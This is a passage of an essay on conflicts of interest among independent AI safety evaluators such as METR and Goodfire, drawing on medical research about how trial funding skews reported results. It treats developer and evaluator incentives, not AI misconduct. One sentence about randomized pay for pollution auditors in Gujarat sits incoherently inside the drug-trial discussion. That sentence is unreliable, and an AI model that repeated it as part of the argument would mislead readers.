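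Developers have begun to set criteria too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It names METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. A record for Accenture would need to show what other work it does with Anthropic, because the Forum's letter would exclude a firm that does a lot of other work with the developer it evaluates.

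### Bak-Coleman's objections

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, in two essays published in November and December 2026. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest in medicine and other sciences. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third cite the Forum's own members. A record should note that Bak-Coleman has dismissed predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", though several of the objections hold up regardless of that view.

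The clearest gap concerns past and future jobs. The question in AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who work for the developer *simultaneously*, so someone who left last month can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and was then credited for work on a METR report covering OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks before helping to write a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. METR disclosed this, even though the answer to the checklist's question was still no.

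The Transluce report has ties that could bias it in different directions. Hewitt's past consulting work might make it more lenient toward OpenAI. Transluce's income might make it harsher, since, according to its independence policy, a much larger share comes from Anthropic's employees than from OpenAI's. Recording only one of these ties would mislead the reader about which way to correct for bias.

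AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival developer. American heart associations are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. They count ties to any company whose product competes with one under discussion, and a panel member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the arrangement. A record might look like this:

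| Tie | Result it favours | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives Goodfire access | Findings that OpenAI can live with | Whether OpenAI pays, and when it can end the access |
| Anthropic invested in Goodfire | Findings that hurt OpenAI | Whether Anthropic still holds the stake, how large it is, and whether it brings any control |
| Anthropic's stake gains value if Goodfire grows | Findings that keep developers willing to work with Goodfire | How much of Goodfire's income comes from developers |

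Anthropic's investment in Goodfire gives Anthropic reasons to want both a harsh report and a tactful one. We can't tell from the record which reason is stronger, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has tried to influence Goodfire's work.

### Donors who own shares

The earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes a less direct connection between AI companies and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three kinds of organization. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' holdings in AI companies.

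Gyges applies the same argument to METR. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, under an earlier name, funded the research centre that METR split off from. Gyges adds that METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

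A shareholding like this can change a result only if the donor cares about the effect on the shares, the evaluator knows or guesses what the donor wants, and the evaluator acts on it. Any of these conditions may not hold. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because donors who give to AI safety out of fear of AI may well prefer an alarming report even at some cost to their investments. A tie through two intermediaries is worth recording, but it deserves much less weight than a direct payment from the developer. The case for disclosure is stronger when one donor provides most of an evaluator's budget, since the evaluator could lose most of its funding by misjudging what that donor wants.

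Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman replies that the structure matters more than individual intentions because the public has to trust it, and asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect those companies. The comparison is fair as a point about legitimacy. But a sale of shares still matters to someone estimating how dangerous a model is, so the record should show it.

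The last objection is about future access, and no disclosure form can fully answer it. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and that hope may not be documented anywhere. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who rely on industry's computers and models, and it can affect their work without any censorship. The practical entry to record is whether the contract lets the developer end access at will, and whether the developer has ever done so after a critical report.

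### How the evaluators answer

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing to AEF-1, and their response prompted the second essay. The Forum had already conceded in its letter that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluation effective.

A more general defence is that few people can do this work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. This is probably true. Someone who has trained a large model will notice when a test is too easy or a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. But the shortage of experts only explains why the ties exist, and evaluators could keep the expertise while limiting the conflict of interest. Under the heart associations' rule, a former OpenAI employee could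 explain OpenAI's systems to colleagues and leave the final judgement to them.

METR's main answer is that it takes no money from the leading AI companies or their employees. This removes one strong incentive, and because METR gives up income to do it, the policy is more persuasive than a promise to be impartial. But the free tokens, the access and the friendships remain, and Barnes herself had written that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Another evaluator, Apollo Research, disagrees with the policy altogether. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in older industries, and that regulators should decide who pays them.

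METR also has a test for the ties it can't remove. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself, and Bak-Coleman uses the same words to suggest that the whole network fails it. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with an assessment, and the conflicts would be judged by someone who doesn't share a building with METR.

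### A tie and a changed finding

A record needs a separate column for evidence that a tie altered a result, which will be empty for most entries. Bak-Coleman's examples document past jobs, an investment and a set of grants, but none includes a comparison with what an evaluator without the tie would have found. They can therefore justify checking a finding more closely, but not correcting it.

METR's reports on Anthropic are some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that an evaluator who depends on its host's goodwill won't publish criticism of it. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),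 published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Public reports alone can't rule out that METR criticized Anthropic more gently than an evaluator with no ties to the company would have.

Redactions give better evidence of a developer's influence than friendships do, because the evaluator can report that material was removed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but had left it free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. This shows that METR's tie to Anthropic limited what readers could see, but not that it changed what METR concluded. Redaction terms also vary between reports. In its *Frontier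 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked four developers for giving it more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had, so a reader should record the redaction rights for each report separately.

To fill in the empty column, a reader would need evidence such as an early draft that differs from the version published after the developer commented, or a rerun of the same test by an evaluator without the tie. Regulators may be able to demand the drafts. Until such evidence is available, the reader should record which way a tie could bias the result, but leave the evaluator's published number unchanged.

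## How much funding shifts findings in medicine and other fields

An interest record shows which way a tie might push a result, but not how far. Medicine offers the best evidence on the size of the effect, because companies have long paid for trials of their own products and researchers have compared thousands of those trials with others. These researchers use "funding bias" to mean a systematic difference in results or conclusions associated with who paid for a study.

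### How often company-funded studies turn out well

Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research, drew on 75 papers for the 2017 edition of its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The previous edition, by Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues (2012), drew on 48 papers.

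Both editions report relative risks, which here means the share of company-funded studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Feature | 2012 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 1.24 (1.14–1.35) | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) |
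| Favourable result on harms | 1.87 (1.54–2.27) | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) |
| Favourable conclusion | 1.31 (1.20–1.44) | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.84 (0.70–1.01) | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) |
| Good blinding (patients and staff don't know who gets which treatment) | 1.32 (1.05–1.65) | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) |

If half of independently funded studies favour the product, a relative risk of 1.27 means that 63 or 64 of every 100 company-funded studies do too. If bias caused the whole difference, it would account for about one in five of the favourable company-funded results. Discarding all of these results would remove roughly four that would have been favourable anyway for each one that bias produced.

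Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2014), in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, give the 2012 edition's relative risk for a positive outcome as 1.32. That edition's abstract gives 1.24 for results and 1.31 for conclusions, so 1.24 is the safer figure to cite for results.

The row on harms is the closest match to AI safety evaluation, but its evidence is the weakest. The 2012 figure looked firm, though it came from only three papers. In 2017, with four papers, the confidence interval widened enough to include the possibility of no difference, and Cochrane rated the evidence very low quality.

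The rows on method are more surprising. Company-funded studies had better blinding than the others and did no worse on randomization, keeping track of patients or selective reporting of outcomes. Because the usual checklist of flaws doesn't explain their more favourable results, some researchers want to count company funding as a flaw in itself, though others object.

Results vary widely around these averages. Probst and colleagues list eleven studies of surgical research, of which five found a significant link between company funding and positive results and six did not. In one sample of orthopaedic research, 86% of company-funded studies were positive, compared with 24% of independent ones. In head and neck cancer trials, company-funded studies were positive less often than independent ones (35% versus 51%), though chance could explain the difference. Most of the eleven studies took their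 samples from a few journals or conferences, so the variation may reflect sampling as much as real differences within surgical research.

Funding appears to shift findings more in nutrition research than in medicine, partly because the nutrition result is reported as a ratio of odds. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the work. Odds are the ratio of favourable to unfavourable findings. If half of the independent papers are favourable, their odds are 1 to 1. Odds four times as high are 4 to 1, which means 80% of the sponsored papers are favourable. That is a relative risk of 1.6, which is larger than the 1.27 for medicine but much smaller than "four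 times" suggests.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

None of these comparisons separates the funder's effect on results from the product's. A company may pay for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, and those trials would turn out well even if everyone involved were impartial. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

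The method takes a difference between two differences. In trials that involved the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, an average of 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, which gave the drug an advantage of 16 points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is therefore

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 points.

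Oostrom applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in trials without a placebo, was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. That difference is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Oostrom defined involvement broadly, to include employing an author or appearing in an author's conflict-of-interest statement. Leaving out those statements reduced the difference only to 0.15.

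This is much better evidence than a simple comparison of company trials with the rest, but nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did randomize how pollution auditors were paid. Here, company trials tended to take place earlier in a drug's life, for instance, and restricting the sample to trials after approval reduced the effect by 15%. Nearly all of the effect came from antidepressants, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect of their own.

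### What companies told the regulator and what they published

Researchers can also measure the shift by comparing journal articles with regulators' records. American law requires a company that wants to sell a drug to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in support of its application, along with the planned analysis, and then to report the results of that analysis. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

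The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and reported 3 accurately. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 94% of trials succeed, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

The drugs' average effect, measured in standard deviations, was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. By the FDA's figures, the published trials alone averaged 0.37. So leaving out trials raised the apparent effect by 0.06, and the way the articles presented the remaining trials raised it by another 0.04. By this rough division, missing trials accounted for a little over half of the increase.

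The average of 32% covers a wide range, from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which uses the same data, notes that the share of unpublished trials ran from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to two thirds for bupropion. Anyone who applied the average to every drug would correct some by about three times as much as needed and others by less than half as much as needed. A regulator who applied one "developer discount" to every AI company would likewise correct some too much and others too little.

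Inflation can also change over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, so the gap had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. Relative to the FDA figure, inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%, but five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, were never published.

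All of these trials came from companies seeking approval, so they can't show whether academics would have reported their own failures more honestly. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them.

### How the shift happens

A sponsor can start by choosing a weak comparator, the treatment its drug is tested against. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can't show whether a competitor's drug is better. Oostrom confirmed that sponsors choose weaker comparators, but the estimate of 0.17 excludes this effect because it compares only trials of the same drugs. The shift across the whole literature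 is therefore probably larger.

Sponsors can also choose which questions get studied. A study of research funded by the food industry found that 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food. No statistical correction to the exercise studies can make up for the missing research on food.

After the trial, the sponsor can change which outcome it presents as the main one. In the 11 antidepressant trials that were published as positive against the FDA's judgement, the drug had failed on the outcome the company named in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favourable one. Readers could not have noticed this from the articles alone. That may be partly why reviewers who relied mainly on published papers found no difference in selective reporting between company-funded and other studies. Another possible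 reason is that academics report outcomes selectively just as often.

Non-publication explained the largest measured share of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the sample reduced the effect by 20%. But most unpublished trials leave no results behind. Of 163 registered antidepressant trials that should have been in the sample, it contained results for only 23%. If there were four unpublished trials for each known one, the effect would fall by about half, and if there were four trials for every one in the sample, it would fall by about 90%. Both estimates are rough and have large errors. The features of trial design that Oostrom could observe, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained about 4% of the effect, though the uncertainty runs from below zero to 45%. The sponsorship effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals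 began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules on openness changed at around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Finally, a sponsor can influence the wording of the conclusion. Cochrane found less agreement between results and conclusions in company-funded studies. Seehusen and Koren (2013), in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, give the example of corticosteroids, which company-funded studies were more likely to call safe. Readers can counter this mechanism more easily than the others by reading the results first and writing their own conclusion before looking at the published one.

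Sismondo (2021) argues in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that "funding is rarely just funding", because drug companies usually do more than pay independent scientists. About 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms. Companies and their contractors carry out most company-sponsored trials from design to analysis, and the academics named as authors may have had little to do with them. On this view, the figures for "sponsorship" mostly measure what happens when a company runs the study, and they may overstate the effect of a grant to a group that keeps control of its own work.

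### Interest gives the direction

A study tends to favour whatever its sponsor would gain from, which isn't always the product being tested. Head-to-head drug trials are the best evidence for this, because the maker of either drug may be the sponsor. In the 2012 review, trials sponsored by the maker of the tested drug were 4.64 times as likely to favour that drug as trials sponsored by the maker of the comparator, according to Seehusen and Koren. The interval is wide, from 2.08 to 10.32, but even its lower end is well above 1.27. Oostrom found the same pattern, with the sponsorship effect equal to 39% of the average advantage in comparisons that included trials without any company involvement, and 83% in comparisons between companies with opposing interests.

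A company can also have an interest in a treatment failing. In 1996 an independent review concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found St John's wort ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's supporters didn't expect it to help such patients. Both findings could be correct, and Pfizer's interest may have affected only the choice of patients.

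Company-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, as a treatment for clogged arteries. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in studies without company money and 0.73 in studies with it. The researchers suggested that a company gains from caution at this stage, because an exaggerated result in animals could lead it to spend heavily on human trials that fail. The studies' conclusions still followed the usual pattern, with 18 of 19 company-funded studies favouring the statin, compared with 21 of 28 studies without company money.

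The explanation is an attractive guess made after the fact, and only three of the studies were funded by companies alone. Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero (2015), in *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, offered a different one. Academics may publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished, while companies may want all of their animal results on record before testing on humans. Adjusting for an estimate of the missing studies reduced the academics' figure from 1.99 to 1.25 and the companies' from 0.73 to 0.58, which removed about half of the gap. If they are right, interest still explains the difference, but it is mainly the academics' interest in publishing a notable paper.

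The pattern reversed in animal studies of glitazones, a group of diabetes drugs. Abdel‐Sattar, Krauth and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship*, found that studies funded only by companies reported much larger benefits than independent ones. The company-funded studies also reported much larger harms, in the form of weight gain, and it is difficult to see how that would benefit a manufacturer. Only six company-funded studies covered benefits, and only four covered harms. Still, a reader who predicted the direction of the results from the manufacturer's interest would have been wrong about either the statins or the glitazones, unless the prediction was flexible enough to fit any result.

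### Loyalty without money

Psychotherapy research has a similar problem that has little to do with money. Allegiance is a therapist's or researcher's belief that a particular treatment is the best. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* describes the hypothesis that a therapy does better in trials when the researcher invented it or supervised the therapists who delivered it. Blinding can't prevent this, because therapists have to know which therapy to give. The proposed causes include enthusiasm for the favoured treatment, poor training of the therapists who deliver the competing treatment, and unpublished null results.

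Humanistic therapy, which relies on empathy and lets the patient lead, has often done worse than other therapies in trials. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports that a high proportion of these trials came from researchers who favored other therapies, and that many used a version of humanistic therapy that wasn't a full treatment. In earlier research on depression, one form of it did as well as other therapies once the analysis controlled for researchers' allegiance. The paper attributes the effect to the ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not to an attempt to cheat. The remedy it describes is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

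AI evaluators have allegiances too. An evaluator who expects a model to fail might test it without tools, which is like delivering a rival therapy poorly in a psychotherapy trial. Rules about payment would not prevent this. The psychotherapists' remedy would be fairly easy to adapt, since a developer and its critic could each set up the model in the way they thought best and run it on the same tasks.

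### Carrying the sizes over to AI

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 48% of a set of hacking tasks, just below a threshold of 50%, and a regulator wants to correct for the developer's interest. It would be a mistake to multiply 48 by 1.27, or to use that ratio to adjust the score in any other way, because it compares how many studies had favourable results and doesn't measure how far any study's result moved.

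Turning it into points takes two more numbers. Suppose that independent studies scatter around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, that a share *q* of them turn out favourable, and that company funding moves every study by the same distance *d*. Then

*d* = *s* × [Φ⁻¹(1.27*q*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

| Share of independent studies that are favourable | Share of company-funded studies | Shift if *s* is 5 points | Shift if *s* is 15 points |
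|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 64% | 1.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 70% | 89% | 3.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 102% (impossible) | none | none |

The same relative risk is therefore consistent with a shift of one point or ten. A score of 48% would stay below the threshold after a one-point shift but go well past it after a ten-point shift. The last row also shows that a relative risk measured in one field can't always hold in another, because the company-funded share can't exceed 100%.

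The antidepressant figures are easier to use because they measure the size of an effect. Correcting the average effect in journals to match the FDA's would reduce it by 17% for the newer drugs and 24% for the older ones, and Oostrom's findings imply a discount of about half. But a drug's effect is a difference between two groups, so these discounts apply only to claims that also compare two things, such as a developer's claim that its model resists misuse better than a rival's. For that kind of claim, a discount of between a sixth and a half is a reasonable first guess. The medical figures give no basis for adjusting a raw score, such as 48%, by a particular number of points, because a raw score isn't a comparison.

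Even the first guess could be too low or too high. Most of the inflation in drug trials seems to come from unpublished results, and AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files to check a developer's system card against. Developers also run most of their own evaluations, much as drug companies run their own trials. Both are reasons to expect a larger bias than in medicine. But an outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a released model in days, while a clinical trial takes months or years, and a developer that expects somebody to check has a reason to be careful.

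Direct evidence of a funding effect can come from any model that both a developer and an outsider have tested, as in Oostrom's pairs of drugs. The gaps on FrontierMath and RE-Bench both fit the developers' interests. OpenAI's score was higher than the outsider's on FrontierMath, where a high score makes a model look impressive, and Anthropic's was lower on RE-Bench, where a high score can suggest danger. But differences in setup can change a score severalfold, so a funding effect of the size found in medicine would be hard to see.

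A better measurement would need many such pairs, like the 180 that Reuel and colleagues found. For each pair, a researcher could subtract the outsider's score from the developer's, then average the differences separately for tests that developers advertise and tests tied to safety thresholds. If developers' interests drive the results, the average should be positive for the advertised tests and negative for the safety tests. But until developers disclose their settings, nobody could tell how much of either average came from the funder and how much from the setup.

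## Whether the funder should count once the method is known

If a developer disclosed every setting, a reader could correct for the setup directly, and it isn't obvious that the reader should also correct for who ran the test. Some researchers think readers should judge the study rather than its author. They argue that if the data, code and method are open, any bias must be somewhere in them, and that careful evaluators shouldn't lose credit because of an employer or a donor. Others answer that a published method is never complete. A report can describe one test perfectly but omit four others that the evaluator tried first, and the evaluator's interests are then some evidence of what those four showed.

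### The 2013 argument over Cochrane's checklist

In 2013, medical researchers argued about whether a trial's funder should count once its method is known. People who write Cochrane's reviews grade each trial with a risk-of-bias tool, which at the time covered six sources of bias and left room for others. Funding was not one of the six, and Lisa Bero, a co-author of Cochrane's review of industry sponsorship, wanted to add it.

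Bero argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, that there was good evidence of its effect, and that the existing items didn't capture that effect. The last point was the strongest, because company-funded trials did as well as others on most of those items and better on blinding. Bero thought that leaving funding out meant assuming reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. Sismondo, who worked on the 2012 edition of the sponsorship review, later came to the same conclusion.

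Bero also pointed out that if companies had paid for every trial in a set, funding could still bias the results, and a reviewer would have no independent trials to compare them with. Readers of AI evaluations are usually in this position, since nearly every combination of model and benchmark has a score reported by only one party.

In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), Jonathan Sterne agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem but argued against recording them in the tool. Skilled professionals run most company trials, following detailed written procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that these trials had worse methods or more fraud. The problems came mainly from unreported trials, selectively reported outcomes and badly chosen comparators. Sterne wanted reviewers of company-funded trials to search harder for missing results and look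 closely at the comparator, but not to dismiss the evidence because of its funding.

Sterne's main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In 2000, a Merck-funded trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers but about five times as many heart attacks (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published article suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or Vioxx had raised it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of the heart risk, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne concluded that the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face", and that readers needed to think harder about the comparator.

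The case supports Bero at least as well. The article disclosed that eleven of its thirteen principal authors had financial ties to Merck and that the other two worked there. A reader who weighed those ties would have had good reason to doubt the naproxen explanation four years before the withdrawal.

Sterne's other example, the flu drug Tamiflu, is harder for Bero to answer. Sterne saw little sense in marking the published Tamiflu trials as biased, because each might be accurate, but the pooled estimate was biased because it almost certainly left out negative trials. A system card can mislead in the same way if every score is correct but the developer has left out the tests that went badly.

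### What Cochrane does now

Cochrane kept funding out of its current risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the tool's five areas as randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result. Cochrane requires reviewers to assess the risk of bias and prefers RoB 2 for randomized trials, but it rates addressing conflicts of interest as "highly desirable", a step below mandatory. It asks reviewers to consider whether a trial raises "notable concern" about conflicts, and how those conflicts could have affected the trial's design, its result and the pooled estimate.

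A separate tool called TACIT helps them make that judgement. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes how reviewers look at a trial's funders and its main academic researchers before judging the trial as a whole. Reviewers also record whether they had enough information to judge. They can then check whether the pooled estimate changes when they leave out the trials that raise concern. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers reviewers an unpublished version and lists early 2026 as the planned submission date for a paper about it.

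Sterne therefore won the argument about the checklist, but Bero achieved much of what the proposal was meant to do, because reviewers now have an organized way to let funding affect their conclusions. Excluding every company-funded trial was never practical, because industry funds 40% of all trials and 69% of drug trials, according to Hróbjartsson in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*.

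### When full disclosure makes the funder irrelevant

The two sides are really disagreeing about conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent, given a third, if anyone who knows the third learns nothing about one of them from the other. Let *D* mean that a model is dangerous, *R* the reported result, *M* everything the reader knows about how the evaluator got that result, and *F* who paid. The funder is irrelevant if

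P(*D* | *R*, *M*, *F*) = P(*D* | *R*, *M*).

Whether this holds depends on how much *M* contains. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a certain cyberattack. A capable model succeeds in half of its test runs, and an incapable one fails every time. The reader then sees an accurate, detailed report of one run, in which the model failed.

If the report comes from an evaluator who always runs the test once and publishes whatever happens, the chance that the model can carry out the attack falls from 50% to

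(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%.

Now suppose that it comes from a developer who runs the test three times and publishes a failed run if there is one. A model that can carry out the attack will fail at least once in three runs 87.5% of the time, so the report is much weaker evidence, and the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.875) / (0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

| What the reader sees | Evaluator with no stake | Developer that picks which run to publish |
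|---|---|---|
| One failed run, with nothing about any others | 33% | 47% |
| The complete record of three runs, all failed | 11% | 11% |
| The complete record of three runs, at least one successful | 100% | 100% |

Readers should draw different conclusions from identical reports by different sources when disclosure is partial, but not when the record is complete. Disclosure also helps an honest developer, because three published failures are more reassuring than one reported by an evaluator with no stake.

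In practice, the reader won't know whether a developer picks which runs to publish, so the size of the correction depends on how likely the reader thinks that is. If the reader thinks there is a 40% chance of it, and that otherwise the developer runs the test once and publishes the result, the answer is 39%. Complete logs don't quite settle the matter, because the claim that they include every run also comes from the developer. Drug trials have public registers for this purpose. In AI, an outsider could do a similar check by comparing the logs with the usage records on the developer's servers.

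The complaint that correcting for the source punishes honest work twice is right in one common case, when the reader has already accounted for the method. Suppose developers' scores on dangerous-capability tests average 10 points lower than outsiders', and weaker tools account for 7 of those points. A reader who has already added 7 points for a developer's weak tools should add only 3 more for the source, because adding the full 10 would count the tools twice. A score from a developer that can show it used good tools also needs a correction of only 3 points.

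In medicine, the design features Oostrom could observe seemed to explain very little of the sponsorship effect, and the few known unpublished trials explained more. This supports Bero's claim that a checklist of methods misses most of the bias, and Sterne's claim about where to look for it.

### Physicians who discounted good and bad trials alike

Readers who consider the funder may give it too much weight. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this by having 269 American specialists in internal medicine each read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied whether a trial's methods were strong, medium or weak, using features such as blinding, sample size and the number of patients who dropped out. They also randomly varied the funding disclosure, which named a drug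 company in some versions and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, in others.

The physicians had more confidence in trials with stronger methods and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But they had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had paid for it, and Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that the drop was similar for high-quality and low-quality studies. According to NEJM Clinician, the physicians trusted NIH-funded trials most.

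The researchers were concerned that physicians were discounting even large, well-designed trials. They wrote that credibility should depend mainly on "methodologic rigor", as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports. But the experiment can't show that the discount was too big, because the drugs were imaginary and there was no true effect to compare with the physicians' judgements. A similar discount for strong and weak trials may even make sense, because readers can't learn from a summary of an excellent trial about a second trial that the company never published. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) sided with the physicians. It also noted that they knew the trials weren't real and that the study was about funding disclosures, which may have made them react more strongly than they would have at work.

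The physicians seem to have made a mistake in rating company-funded trials as less rigorous even when the described methods were the same. A reader who does this and then separately corrects for the source has counted the funder twice. To avoid this, someone can grade an evaluation's method with the evaluator's name removed and consider the interest record only afterwards.

### Source-weighting as a political weapon

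A reader who can choose which ties to count can reject almost any report. Critics of METR cite its staff's friendships, an American official can call a Chinese laboratory's results propaganda, and a developer can dismiss a non-profit because a rival's employees donate to it. Medical reviewers have a similar problem. In its slides on the *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials*, Cochrane describes their practice as "simultaneous underreporting and over-interpretation" of conflicts. Some reviewers may mention funding mainly when they dislike a finding, though carelessness could also explain the pattern.

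Ignoring the source of an evaluation also introduces bias, because a developer decides which of its logs outsiders can see. If readers may judge only the published method, whoever can keep bad runs private has an advantage.

A regulator can make source corrections harder to abuse by setting their sizes before any results arrive and using the same size for everyone with the same kind of tie. It should also publish its estimate with and without the correction, much as TACIT's users compare pooled estimates. If the decision is the same either way, nobody needs to argue about the evaluator's personal or financial ties. If the correction alone pushes the estimate over a threshold, the regulator should pay for a rerun before relying on it. Because a correction moves an estimate by a limited amount, a report can't be thrown out just because of who funded it.

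### Matching the correction to what outsiders can check

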